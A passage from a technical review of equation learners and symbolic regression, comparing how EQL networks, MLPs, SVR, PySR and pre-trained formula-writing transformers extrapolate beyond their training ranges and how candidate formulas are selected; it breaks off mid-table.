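The advantage persisted on several larger problems. Martius and Lampert simulated robot arms with three, four and five joints that move in a plane, so the hand's position is given by sines and cosines of sums of the joint angles. Each joint swung up to 90 degrees either way in training and up to 180 in the test. All methods had errors of about 0.012 inside the training range.

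| RMSE on robot arms, wider swings | EQL | MLP | SVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three joints, hand position | 0.028 | 0.369 | 0.235 |
| Four joints, hand position | 0.018 | 0.415 | 0.590 |
| Five joints, all segment positions | 0.036 | 0.346 | 0.260 |

The EQL's results varied from run to run. On the five-joint arm, the standard deviation over five random starts was 0.035, as large as the average error. More noise made the task harder, but more data compensated for the noise.

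For the real double pendulum, the first recorded swing gave 819 samples for training and validation. The EQL predicted the second, wilder swing perfectly, while the MLP's and SVR's predictions were unusable. This was only partly a test on real data, because Martius and Lampert computed the positions of the pendulum's tips, rather than measuring them, using the exact formula that the EQL then had to find from the angles.

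Three invented formulas with four inputs were harder:

- F-1: y = ⅓(sin(πx₁) + sin(2πx₂ + π/8) + x₂ − x₃x₄)
- F-2: y = ⅓(sin(πx₁) + x₂cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²)
- F-3: y = ⅓((1 + x₂)sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄)

The training range was −1 to 1 for each input, and the far region extended to 2. On F-1, the equation learner (EQL) found the correct formula. Its error in the far region was 0.026, compared with 0.92 for the MLP and 1.2 for SVR.

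On F-2 its far error was also 0.026, although the formula was wrong. The correct one multiplies x₂ by a cosine, which takes two hidden layers. The selected network had only one, and added two waves whose phases shift with x₂. A simple identity shows how this can work. With θ for 2πx₁ + π/4,

1.21 sin(θ + 0.41x₂) − 1.21 sin(θ − 0.41x₂) = 2.42 sin(0.41x₂) cos θ.

At x₂ = 1 the right-hand side is 0.96 cos θ instead of the true cos θ. At x₂ = 2 it is 1.77 cos θ instead of 2 cos θ, and at x₂ = 5 it is 2.15 cos θ instead of 5 cos θ. The test stopped at x₂ = 2, so the formula passed even though it would fail further out. This network also used fewer units than the true formula needs, so a preference for simple networks favoured it.

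### Where the advantage disappeared

On F-3, nine of the ten runs settled on a wrong formula. They approximated the product of (1 + x₂) and a sine with (x₁ + x₁x₂) times a cosine, whose amplitude grows with x₁, while the sine's does not. The EQL's far extrapolation error was 0.35, only slightly lower than the MLP's 0.40 and SVR's 0.39.

The network could represent the true formula, but no training run found it. The true formula was sparser than the wrong one, so the selection rule should have preferred it if any run had produced it. When Martius and Lampert removed cosine from the list of units, the EQL always found the correct formula and its far-extrapolation error fell to 0.011. But they knew that F-3 contains no cosine, which a user with unexplained data would not know.

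The X-ray test used measurements for which no closed formula exists. When an electron beam hits an atom, the atom emits X-rays at characteristic energies, which rise roughly with the square of the atomic number. The training set had 70 data points, and the test set had 14 measurements for the nine heaviest elements in the data. SVR matched the EQL, and the MLP was significantly worse. Unlike SVR, the EQL produced readable formulas.

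SVR probably did well because the test points were so close to the training range. The atomic numbers, divided by 100, ran from 0.10 to 0.91 in training and up to 1.00 in the test. Even with γ = 1, which gave the narrowest bumps allowed in the pendulum test, the bump around the last training point loses less than 1% of its height over that distance, so the SVR would hardly have begun to return to its constant.

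The last problem was a pendulum hanging from a cart that slides along a rail and is held by a spring and a damper. Two of the four outputs are copies of inputs. The other two are accelerations, and both are fractions with sin²x₂ + 1 in the denominator. The EQL had no division, so it could not express them.

| RMSE outside the training range | Near: EQL | Near: MLP | Near: SVR | Far: EQL | Far: MLP | Far: SVR |
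|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.026 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| F-2 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| F-3 | 0.047 | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| F-3, EQL without cosine | 0.010 | – | – | 0.011 | – | – |
| Cart-pendulum | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.227 | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.639 |

In the near region of the cart-pendulum, the MLP's error was less than a third of the EQL's and varied much less between runs. In the far region, the two errors were about equal, and both were far lower than the 0.96 from always predicting 0. The MLP was therefore the safer choice here. The EQL made large gains only when its units could express the true formula, or something very close to it, and training found that formula. Its units could not express the cart-pendulum's formula closely enough, and training did not find the formula for F-3.

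### Adding division

Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, tried to fix both weaknesses. Their main change was to put division units in the last layer. Division is difficult to train because a/b and its slope go to infinity as b approaches zero. The units therefore use only positive denominators, and return a/b if b is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A penalty of θ − b applies whenever b falls below θ. During training θ shrinks as 1/√(t + 1), where t counts the passes through the data, so the units gradually approach true division.

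Every 50 passes, the procedure also includes a penalty round, which draws inputs from the whole expected test range, including the outer region, and penalises forbidden denominators and outputs beyond ±10. These inputs come without correct outputs, but the round still gives the network information about the test range and the allowed size of outputs. The MLP and SVR were trained without this information.

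On a simple fraction, sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1), the new network found the correct formula in all ten runs. Eureqa, a commercial program for search-based symbolic regression, missed it four times out of five. On F-3, the new network had an extrapolation error of 0.01 in every run, with cosine still among the available functions. F-4 is harder because it contains a sine inside a cosine and needs three hidden layers. The network found it only about half the time, even when 40 points from outside the training range were used to help choose the model.

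The models for the cart-pendulum were chosen partly using the same 40 points. For each method with random starts, the table gives the median, lowest and highest errors over ten runs.

| Cart-pendulum, outside the training range | Median RMSE | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| EQL with division | 0.06 | 0.04 to 4.20 |
| EQL without division | 0.17 | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| MLP | 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Eureqa | 0.19 | 0.15 to 17.2 |
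| SVR | 0.36 | – |

The equation learner's median error is a third of the MLP's, but one of its ten runs failed badly, with an error of 4.20. If the other nine all had errors of 0.06, the average would be 0.47, more than twice the MLP's. Sahoo and colleagues say that trying more values of λ makes such failures less likely. The original motive for this research was to avoid catastrophic failures, and a user who needs to avoid them might still prefer the MLP.

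The researchers also used the learned formulas to control a simulated cart with a pole on it. The training data showed the pole swinging near its lowest position while the cart received random pushes, and the task was to swing the pole up and balance it. At each step, the controller used the learned model to simulate 1,000 random sequences of pushes, then applied the first push of the best sequence. After two random 20-second runs, one for training and one for choosing the model, the EQL with division succeeded in most attempts. The MLP swung the pole round but came nowhere near balancing it. The upright position was far outside the training data, and success depended on learning a correct formula.

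### Denominators that change sign

The 2018 division unit cannot represent 1/x on both sides of zero, because it accepts only positive denominators. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, explain why training fails without that restriction. Suppose the truth is 1/x, the model is 1/(x + a), and training should bring a to 0. A data point at x contributes to the slope of the squared error in proportion to

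a / (x(x + a)³).

If a is 1, a point at x = 1 contributes 0.125 and a point at x = −2 contributes 0.5. Both push a down towards 0, as they should. A point at x = −0.5 contributes −16 and pushes a up. Points between −a and 0 always push the wrong way, and the contributions of different points can cancel.

To avoid this, they let the weights be complex numbers, which have an imaginary part as well as a real one. If a has a nonzero imaginary part, x + a is never zero for a real x, so a can move around the obstacle on its way to 0. Only the real part of the network's output counts towards the error. A penalty on the imaginary parts grows from very weak to very strong during training, which brings the weights back to real numbers. The complex versions of the logarithm and the square root also accept negative inputs, so the network can include these functions too.

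The test used ten formulas with one or two inputs, including fractions whose denominators cross zero inside the training range. The models trained on 128 exact points between −2 and 2 and were tested outside that range, with every input between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4. There, the complex network's mean squared error, averaged over five runs, was below 0.000001 on all ten formulas. PySR did about as well on nine, but its average error on the tenth, a fraction, was 2.1.

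The 2018 network did very badly in this comparison. Its mean squared error outside the training range was 130 on the quadratic 2.48x² + 1.92x − 0.68, which needs no division and which the network's product units can express. The likely cause is too little training. With 128 points, batches of 64 and 10,000 passes, the network made about 20,000 weight updates, whereas the settings that Sahoo and colleagues used for their formulas imply at least 4.5 million. The comparison therefore shows that complex weights work, but not how much they add to a well-trained version of the older network. It included no MLP or SVR.

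None of the ten formulas contains a sine or a cosine. Garmaev and colleagues say that these functions remain hard to learn over wide ranges, because the contributions of different points cancel in the same way, and training finds the right frequency only if it starts close to that frequency. The original pendulum data covered less than one period, which avoided much of this difficulty.

### Counting triangulations

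The simulated tests above all started from a known formula. *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (Altman, Carifio and colleagues, 2018) applies the EQL to a counting problem with no known formula. In string theory, the extra dimensions of space can take the form of a Calabi-Yau manifold. One way to make these manifolds starts from a list of 473,800,776 four-dimensional polytopes, the higher-dimensional versions of polygons. Each suitable way of cutting a polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, gives a manifold, so the number of these triangulations is an upper limit on the number of distinct manifolds.

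Altman and colleagues predicted the number of triangulations of each facet (a three-dimensional side of a polytope) and multiplied these numbers together. The whole number h¹·¹, which runs up to 491, is a rough measure of a facet's complexity. They could count triangulations exactly for only 1% of the 46 million distinct facets, nearly all with h¹·¹ of 14 or less. They trained the networks on facets with h¹·¹ from 6 to 11 and used them to predict the logarithm of the count for 12, 13 and 14.

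| Average error in the logarithm | h¹·¹ = 12 | h¹·¹ = 13 | h¹·¹ = 14 | Mean prediction at 14 (truth 12.64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-trees | 9.1% | 11.6% | 17.4% | 10.18 |
| Ordinary network | 5.9% | 6.6% | 10.9% | 11.09 |
| EQL | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 12.49 |

Extra-trees averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which averages training outputs, so it can't predict more than the largest output in its training data. It also trained on slightly simpler facets, from 5 to 10, and had only 4 inputs, while the networks had 22. The ordinary network, which had sigmoid and tanh units, became less accurate as the counts grew, while the EQL's error didn't rise. However, Altman and colleagues tried six training ranges for the EQL and kept the one that did best on 12 to 14. With two of the other ranges, its error was about 7.5%, higher than the ordinary network's error at 12 and 13.

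They knew that a test only three steps beyond the training range was weak evidence for accuracy at h¹·¹ = 491, so they ran a similar test on three-dimensional polytopes, where exact or nearly exact counts extend much further. An EQL trained on facets up to 11 had errors between 2% and 14% from 12 to 30. Encouraged by this, they estimated the total for four dimensions at 10 to the power 10,505, give or take 293 in the exponent. Almost all of it came from the single polytope with h¹·¹ = 491. The margin of error assumes that the 4.4% error at 12 to 14 still holds at 491.

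Two years later, *Bounding the Kreuzer-Skarke Landscape* (Demirtas, McAllister and Rios-Tascon, 2020) proved that the number is at most about 10⁹²⁸, so the estimate was too high by more than 9,500 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the facets' counts causes some overcounting, because the triangulations of neighbouring facets need not match where they meet, but this can't explain the gap. A general bound in the same paper limits a single facet to fewer than about 10⁹⁴⁰ triangulations, whereas the EQL predicted about 10⁴⁶⁷⁰ and 10⁴⁷⁷¹ for the two largest. *Further Bounding the Kreuzer-Skarke Landscape* (MacFadden, Orevkov and Stepniczka, 2026) has since lowered the limit on distinct manifolds from 10⁴²⁸ to 10²⁹⁶.

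The choice of units probably caused the error. This EQL had only squaring and product units in one hidden layer, so its formula was a quadratic in 22 inputs, with up to 276 coefficients. Altman and colleagues could not interpret it. The logarithm of the proved bound grows roughly linearly with h¹·¹, while a quadratic grows much faster once the inputs are large. Between 12 and 14, a quadratic and a straight line can be nearly the same, and both predict better than a network whose output is levelling off. The EQL did better there because its growth rate was more accurate over a short range. It had not found a law for the counts, so there was no reason to expect an accurate prediction at 491.

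## Choosing a model with and without forty outside points

For each problem, Sahoo and colleagues trained an equation learner with 26 strengths of the penalty on weights and three network depths, which gave 78 networks, each a candidate formula. Many of them fit the training data down to the noise but give different predictions outside the training range. The usual choice is the network with the lowest validation error, the error on held-back points from the training range, but this is a poor guide to which network extrapolates.

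### Two selection rules

Martius and Lampert relied on simplicity. They ranked the networks by validation error and again by the number of active hidden units, then chose the one with the smallest sum of squared ranks. Sahoo and colleagues found this unreliable on harder problems, because two networks with practically identical errors still get different ranks. They replaced the ranks with the values themselves, scaled to between 0 and 1 across all candidates. Their sparsity rule picks the network with the smallest value of

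½ṽ² + ½s̃²,

where ṽ is the scaled validation error and s̃ the scaled number of active units. The other rule needs 40 labelled points from the outer region, meaning inputs with their correct outputs. It picks the network with the smallest value of

½ṽ² + ½ẽ²,

where ẽ is the scaled error on those 40 points.

The 40-point rule has no sparsity term because Sahoo and colleagues found, when they searched for the best weights, that the term made the choice worse once outside points were available. They suspect that the number of units is a poor measure of simplicity. For example, sin x takes one unit, while the equivalent 2 sin(x/2) cos(x/2) takes three (a sine, a cosine and a product). Training may find the longer version more easily, and the sparsity term then penalises a correct formula. The term can also favour a wrong formula, as it did on F-2 in 2016.

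The search for weights used the same problems on which the paper reports its results, and scored the weights by how many formulas were identified correctly. This favours both rules somewhat, though for the sparsity rule any weight between 0.3 and 0.9 on validation error worked about equally well.

### Results on random formulas

Sahoo and colleagues generated eight test formulas at random to avoid choosing convenient ones by hand. Four had two hidden layers (RE2) and four had three (RE3). The formulas came from the EQL's own architecture, so the EQL could express every one of them, unlike the MLP or SVR. Training inputs lay between −1 and 1, and the outer region extended to ±2. The table gives the RMSE in the outer region, as a median over ten runs for the EQL and the MLP. Without outside points, the EQL was selected by the sparsity rule, and the other two by validation error alone.

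| Formula | EQL, no outside points | EQL, 40 points | MLP, no outside points | MLP, 40 points | SVR, no outside points | SVR, 40 points | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE2-1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 6.73 |
| RE2-2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 2.57 |
| RE2-3 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 1.47 | 0.90 | 17.72 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| RE2-4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 13.89 | 1.51 | 5.36 |
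| RE3-1 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 1.04 | 11.79 | 0.96 | 1.65 |
| RE3-2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.03 | 1.85 | 11.28 | 1.81 | 72.26 |
| RE3-3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 17.67 |
| RE3-4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.89 | 1.64 | 17.67 | 1.23 | 3.15 |

Choosing the model with the 40 outside points cut the EQL's median error on RE2-1 from 0.27 to 0.02 and prevented some very large errors. On RE3-2, the EQL's worst run had an error of 4.65 under the sparsity rule and 0.06 with the outside points. On RE2-3 and RE3-1, the outside points hardly helped, because the EQL never learned those formulas well.

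The MLP's error barely changed on RE2-1, from 1.60 to 1.54, and improved most on RE3-3. All its candidates were tanh networks, so none had the right formula, and selecting with the 40 points could not find it. For SVR, using the points mainly removed extreme failures. Its error on RE2-3 fell from 17.72 to 0.59, but both this and the EQL's 0.52 are worse than always predicting 0.

The last column probably contains errors. Sahoo and colleagues say they expected outputs between −3 and 3. If the outputs were in that range, predicting 0 could not give an RMSE above 3, but five of the eight values are higher. If 72.26 were right for RE3-2, the MLP's 1.85 would be an excellent result, yet they call the MLP's performance unacceptable.

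Outside points also helped Eureqa, the search-based program, on the hand-written formula F-4. Its median error fell from 0.85 to 0.18, and the error of its best run fell from 0.54 to 0.01. If both best-run figures come from the same searches, Eureqa had found the right formula at least once, but the selection rule without outside points did not select it. SVR's error on F-4 rose from 0.91 to 1.28.

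### What outside information gives away

Forty points are enough to choose one network out of 78 because the choice takes very little information. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, an RMSE estimated from 40 points is typically within about 11% of the true value. That is too imprecise to distinguish an error of 0.010 from one of 0.011, but it easily distinguishes 0.02 from 0.27, and wrong formulas usually have errors that large outside the training range.

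The same 40 points would be nearly useless for fitting a flexible curve, because with four inputs the outer region is 15 times the size of the training range, which holds 9,000 training points. The 40 points therefore help almost only those methods that already have a correct formula among their candidates. This is a real advantage of formula-finding methods, but it is not pure extrapolation. Selecting a model with the 40 points tests whether the candidates include a good formula. Only selection by the sparsity rule tests whether someone with data from the training range alone would choose that formula.

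The penalty rounds in the 2018 network's training use weaker outside information, because they include inputs from the test range but not the matching outputs. They help rule out formulas that divide by zero or produce very large outputs in the test range, but they don't help to choose between two formulas that both stay within the output limit of ±10. For instance, the polynomial that approximates the cosine is still within that limit at x = 4 and would pass.

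In 2016, Martius and Lampert wrote that unlabelled data from the test region were impossible to obtain in their setting. The 2018 version is therefore an easier problem, but often a realistic one, since an engineer usually knows a machine's operating limits. SVR had no penalty rounds but could have used the same limits. If the true outputs on RE2-3 stayed within ±3, SVR must have predicted values beyond ±14 somewhere to have an RMSE of 17.72. Rejecting every hyperparameter setting whose predictions left ±10 in the test range would have removed that failure without any labelled points from that range.

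### The informed equation learner

*Informed Equation Learning* (Werner, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) kept both selection rules and changed the network. The new network, the iEQL, has division, logarithm, exponential and square-root units in every hidden layer. An expert can forbid combinations, such as a cosine of a cosine, and give each operation a complexity score. For motor data, engineers suggested a score of 2 for multiplication and 10 for cosine. Training then penalises the total score of the weights still in use. It also uses more outside information than before, with a penalty round after every pass through the data instead of every 50 passes.

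On seven formulas made of sines, cosines, products and fractions, the iEQL had an error at the noise level of 0.01 in all five runs. The 2018 network had the same median errors but occasionally failed, with an error of 1.38 in its worst run. The methods differed more clearly on four harder formulas. The test region for these four includes the training range, which makes up a quarter of the region for the two formulas with two inputs and a sixteenth for the other two.

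| Median RMSE | Mean of training outputs | MLP | PySR, better of two settings | EQL with division | iEQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: exponential plus cosine | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| A2: difference of logarithms | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| A3: bell curve over a quadratic | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A4: fraction with an exponential in the denominator | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

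The MLP matches the iEQL on A3 because that function is almost 0 outside the training range, where a flat continuation is right. The comparison is uneven because the formula-finding methods were selected using 40 labelled points from outside the training range, while the MLP was selected on validation error. PySR also trained on only 1,000 of the 10,000 points, because larger datasets used too much memory.

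Werner and colleagues also tested how their method chooses between two formulas that are about equally simple. They generated data from 8 cos(0.5x) − 4 for x between −1 and 1, where the curve looks like a parabola. When squares and cosines carried equal penalties, the sparsity rule mostly chose a parabola, because training finds squares more easily than cosines. Lowering the penalty on cosines produced a cosine, and lowering it on squares produced a parabola. At x = 6 the cosine formula gives −11.9 and the best-fitting parabola gives −31.4, so the penalties set by the expert determined the extrapolation.

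These data are less ambiguous than they seem. The best parabola differs from the cosine formula by 0.0016 in root mean square, against noise of 0.01, so its mean squared error is only 2.5% higher. That difference almost disappears on a scale from 0 to 1, but with 10,000 points it changes the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data under the model) by about 125. A statistical criterion that accounts for the number of points would easily choose the cosine.

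This scaling can lead to large errors on real data. Werner and colleagues modelled the power loss of an electric machine, training on about 80% of its operating range and testing on all of it. They used the sparsity rule, since outside points may not be available in practice. With the iEQL, this gave a simple quadratic formula with an error of 0.03 watts. Applying the same rule to PySR's candidates gave formulas with median errors of 188 and 230 watts in the two settings. With PySR's own selection method, the errors were 0.47 and 0.02 watts.

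For example, suppose the worst formula on a list has an error of 1,000 watts and the longest has 40 parameters, and we scale by these maximum values. A formula with an error of 230 watts and 8 parameters then scores ½(0.23² + 0.2²) = 0.046, while one with an error of 0.02 watts and 17 parameters scores ½(0 + 0.425²) = 0.090. The first has the lower score, so the rule picks it even though its error is 11,500 times larger. This happens because scaling by one very large error shrinks the differences among the other formulas' errors.

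### Picking from a ranked list

PySR and similar programs return a list with the most accurate formula found at each length, called a Pareto front. As *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) explains, the list itself gives no measure of how much extra accuracy justifies a longer formula. PySR's score, as given in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025), compares each formula with the next shorter one:

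score = −(ln Lᵢ − ln Lᵢ₋₁) / (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁),

where L is the training error and c the complexity. A high score marks the point where a little extra length buys a large drop in error.

Statistical criteria combine the log-likelihood with a penalty for complexity. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a fixed penalty for each fitted constant, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty per constant that grows with the size of the dataset. Description length also penalises every symbol in the formula and the precision its constants need.

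In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) tested these criteria on seven known formulas. They mixed each formula with 100 altered versions that all fitted the noisy training data better than the true formula did. On average, the true formula ranked 62nd by training error, 9th by AIC, 6th by BIC and 5th by description length, so even the best criterion did not usually rank it first.

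*Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions* (Kronberger, de França and colleagues, 2026) reports searches on 34 datasets and estimates that description length beats AIC 89% of the time and BIC 73% of the time. BIC with an added penalty for symbols did as well as description length, so most of the gain came from that penalty. *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming* (Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) found that no criterion was reliable across 20 real datasets and that PySR's score was often unstable.

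These studies mainly measure interpolation. Soltani and colleagues draw their test points from the training range. One of Kronberger and colleagues' datasets has a test range slightly wider than its training range (−0.5 to 10.5, compared with 0.05 to 10). On that test range, selecting models by description length gave an R² of 0.996, and selecting by AIC gave 0.979.

*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) chose among formulas of similar accuracy and length by picking the one whose surface looked most like a neural network's. This is sensible within the range of the data, where the networks were generally more accurate. Outside that range, it would favour formulas that extrapolate in the same arbitrary way as the network.

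Fall (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, tests model selection outside the training range. In one example, PySR was trained on a noisy quadratic between −2 and 2 and tested between 3 and 5. Its default rule chose an exponential with an R² of −43 in the test region, although its list of candidates included a formula that scored 0.48. The exponential also fit the training data worse. Its mean squared error was seven times the other formula's, and its R² inside the training range was 0.82, compared with 0.98. Fall treats the two as nearly tied on the training data because their errors differ by only 0.01, but a rule that put more weight on accuracy would have avoided this failure.

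Fall proposes a rule that fits a parabola to the ten or so points closest to each edge of the training range, estimates the slope and curvature there, and discards formulas that don't match. It then picks the simplest remaining formula. The test used 20 formulas with five runs each, and covered a region directly beside the training range and equally wide.

| Selection rule | Share of runs with R² above 0.5 outside the training range |
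|---|---|
| PySR's default | 14% |
| Edge slopes and curvatures | 34% |
| Penalties on unstable extrapolation | 34% |
| Description length | 35% |

The three alternatives more than double PySR's success rate, and the differences between them are too small to matter. All three still fail in about two thirds of runs. The new rule gave no overall gain on 20 formulas taken from or modelled on SRBench, a shared benchmark. Both it and PySR's default succeeded in 60% of those runs.

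In another test, Fall trained on erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x) between −15 and 15 and tested from 15 to 40. In the test range, the true function is a small ripple around 1, so always predicting 1 would score an R² of about 0. The median R² was between −166 and −177 for all four rules. Fall attributes this at least partly to the search, whose list did not include a formula that extrapolates well.

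## Formula-writing transformers against MLP and SVR

The selection rules above can only choose among formulas that a search has found, and in Fall's last example none of those extrapolated well. A pre-trained transformer generates candidate formulas without a new search. The developers of two such transformers have compared them with an MLP and SVR outside the training range. Both comparisons used textbook formulas with a few inputs and test ranges twice as wide as the training range.

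### From data points to a formula

Pre-training starts with randomly generated formulas. For their system UniSymNet, Li and colleagues generated 1.5 million with up to four inputs and 3.75 million with five to ten. The generator draws a tree of operations such as addition and multiplication, inserts functions such as sine, exponential and square root at random places, and replaces some inputs x with wx + b, where w and b are random. It then picks an interval between −10 and 10 for each input, draws 200 points and computes the outputs. The 200 points and the formula make one training example.

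The encoder, the first of the transformer's two parts, condenses the 200 points into a summary that doesn't depend on their order. Because values can differ by many orders of magnitude, UniSymNet and several other systems first convert each number to bits for its sign, exponent and leading digits. For example, 20.25 is represented as 1.265625 × 2⁴.

The decoder then writes the formula one symbol at a time. Most systems use prefix notation, which puts each operation before its inputs. The formula x² + sin x becomes the sequence +, square, x, sin, x, and needs no brackets. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, given the summary and the symbols so far. Pre-training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct symbol.

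This training objective compares the symbols in the formulas rather than the curves they produce. A decoder that writes cos x when the true formula is sin x gets only one symbol wrong, but the curve is quite different. If it writes 2 sin x cos x for sin 2x, the curve is correct even though most of the symbols are wrong. Li and colleagues reduce this second problem by using the shorter of two equivalent formulas as the target for both.

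For a new dataset, always taking the most probable next symbol can miss the most probable formula. Suppose the decoder gives + a probability of 0.6 as the first symbol and × a probability of 0.4. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after + and 0.9 after ×, the formula that starts with × is twice as probable (0.36 against 0.18). Beam search avoids this mistake by extending several partial formulas at once and keeping the most probable ones. UniSymNet keeps 20 and passes five complete candidates to the next step.

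The candidates still need accurate constants. An optimiser called BFGS adjusts them step by step from initial guesses to lower the error on the data. It can get stuck at poor values, so UniSymNet restarts it ten times. These systems then usually return the candidate that fits best. Every step after pre-training uses only data from the training range, so this final choice has the same weakness as choosing an equation learner by its validation error.

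### What the decoder writes

NeSymReS, which Biggio and colleagues published in 2021, was the first large pre-trained transformer for this task. Its decoder writes only a skeleton of the formula, with the symbol C for every constant, so the optimiser has to find the constants without predicted starting values. E2E ("end-to-end"), the transformer by Kamienny and colleagues, writes the constants as well, which gives the optimiser a starting point. SymFormer also predicts the constants, but through a separate numerical output alongside the symbols.

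UniSymNet's decoder writes the wiring of a small network, similar to the equation learner (EQL). The units compute the identity, sine, cosine, exponential and logarithm. Products, quotients and powers come from combining exponentials and logarithms:

x₁x₂ = exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂),  x₁/x₂ = exp(ln x₁ − ln x₂),  x^λ = exp(λ ln x).

To compute x₁²/x₂, two logarithm units feed one exponential unit with weights 2 and −1. Because the exponent is an ordinary weight, the network can represent x^(2/3) directly, while an EQL would need a special unit for that power. One exponential unit can also multiply any number of factors, whereas the EQL's product units take two. The decoder outputs the number of layers, a zero, and then the positions of the nonzero weights.

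Logarithms of negative numbers are undefined, so for the textbook problems the system turns the wiring back into an ordinary formula before fitting the constants. It either fits each exponent freely or chooses it from a short list of whole numbers and ±0.5. The list favours the kind of exponent found in textbook formulas.

### UniSymNet on textbook formulas

Li and colleagues trained UniSymNet, NeSymReS, an MLP and SVR on standard sets of symbolic regression test formulas with one or two inputs, such as Nguyen, Livermore and Keijzer. UniSymNet had the highest R² in both interpolation and extrapolation. Li and colleagues also plotted the models' curves for x³ + x² + x and x^(2/3). All four models fitted the training data well. Outside the training range, the two transformers, UniSymNet and NeSymReS, did better than the MLP and SVR, and UniSymNet stayed close to the true curve on both problems.

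The size of the advantage is hard to judge. Li and colleagues show the scores only in charts and don't state the training ranges. The test interval also includes the training range, and even the idealised straight-line continuation of the cubic scores 0.91 on such an interval.

The second example, x^(2/3), is easier for a network than the first. Suppose the training range were 0 to 4 and the test interval 0 to 6. A model that continued along the tangent at x = 4 would predict 3.36 at x = 6, where the true value is 3.30, and its R² on the test interval would be above 0.999. A model that kept its value at x = 4 would score 0.91, and one that dropped at once to the average of the training outputs would score 0.09. The curve is almost straight between 4 and 6, so a well-trained ReLU network could do nearly as well as the correct formula. If an MLP does badly on this example, its activation or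 training is a more likely cause than a general limit of neural networks.

UniSymNet recovered four of the twelve Nguyen formulas, including the cubic x³ + x² + x. A plot of one of the other eight would have shown how a wrong formula behaves outside the training range.

Every target in these sets combines arithmetic, powers, sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms, so UniSymNet can write it exactly, while the MLP and SVR can only approximate it. This is a fair test for someone who expects a law of that kind, but it provides little evidence about data whose law needs other functions or has no short formula. The textbook formulas are also simple. On 200 random formulas with up to four inputs and no noise, UniSymNet's average R² was only 0.78, even though these formulas came from the same kind of generator as its pre-training examples.

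### Close fits from wrong formulas

Li and colleagues also ran several formula-finding methods 20 times on each textbook problem and counted how often R² exceeded 0.99 on new points from the training range and how often each method recovered the true formula. TPSR, the system from *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, adds a search to E2E.

| Share of runs with R² above 0.99 / with the true formula | NeSymReS | E2E | TPSR | UniSymNet |
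|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen (12 problems) | 42% / 17% | 85% / 0% | 92% / 8% | 92% / 33% |
| Livermore (22) | 27% / 5% | 66% / <1% | 82% / 5% | 100% / 41% |
| Keijzer (12) | 58% / 8% | 67% / 1% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 42% |
| Constant (8) | 50% / 25% | 100% / 1% | 88% / 13% | 100% / 75% |
| Jin (6) | 17% / 0% | 97% / 0% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 50% |

All four systems fit the data far more often than they recover the true formula. E2E fits the Nguyen problems twice as often as NeSymReS but recovers none of their formulas, while NeSymReS recovers 17%. One likely reason is that E2E puts a number wherever a constant could go. If it returns 0.99x³ + 1.01x² + x for x³ + x² + x, the formula doesn't count as recovered. E2E's formulas for these problems average 22.8 symbols and operations, compared with 9.2 for the true formulas and 9.3 for UniSymNet's.

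UniSymNet's 33% recovery rate on the Nguyen problems partly reflects tuning on those same test problems. Li and colleagues tried three error measures for fitting the constants and chose squared error for every set except Nguyen, where absolute error let the system recover one more formula, sin x + sin y². With squared error, the recovery rate was 25%.

The same gap appears on physics formulas from the Feynman lectures. When the noise level rose from 0 to 0.1, UniSymNet's average R² fell only from 0.979 to 0.960, but its recovery rate fell from 57% to 28%.

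How much a wrong formula matters outside the training range varies a lot. Li and colleagues list some of the formulas that UniSymNet returned, together with their R² and whether they count as recovered. For x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² it returned

4.2x(0.032x² + x − 0.692)⁴ + 0.084,

with an R² of 0.9999. Between x = 2 and x = 5 this is within 1% of the truth. At x = −2 the true value is 36 and the formula gives −363. It must have come from positive inputs only, and a test with negative inputs would expose it at once.

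For x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the returned formula was 0.826x + 1.03x²(x + 0.49)² + 2.33, which is also wrong. Its leading terms when expanded are 1.03x⁴ + 1.01x³, close to the correct x⁴ + x³. It is 2% too high at x = 10 and 1% too low at x = −4. Its worst relative errors are near x = 0, where it gives 2.33 instead of 0. This formula extrapolates better than it interpolates near zero, so a recovery rate can understate how well a method extrapolates.

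### Two examples that do not meet the definition

Two of the listed formulas count as recovered even though they differ from the true formulas by more than an added constant or a constant factor, the only differences the paper's definition allows.

| | Livermore-5 | Livermore-6 |
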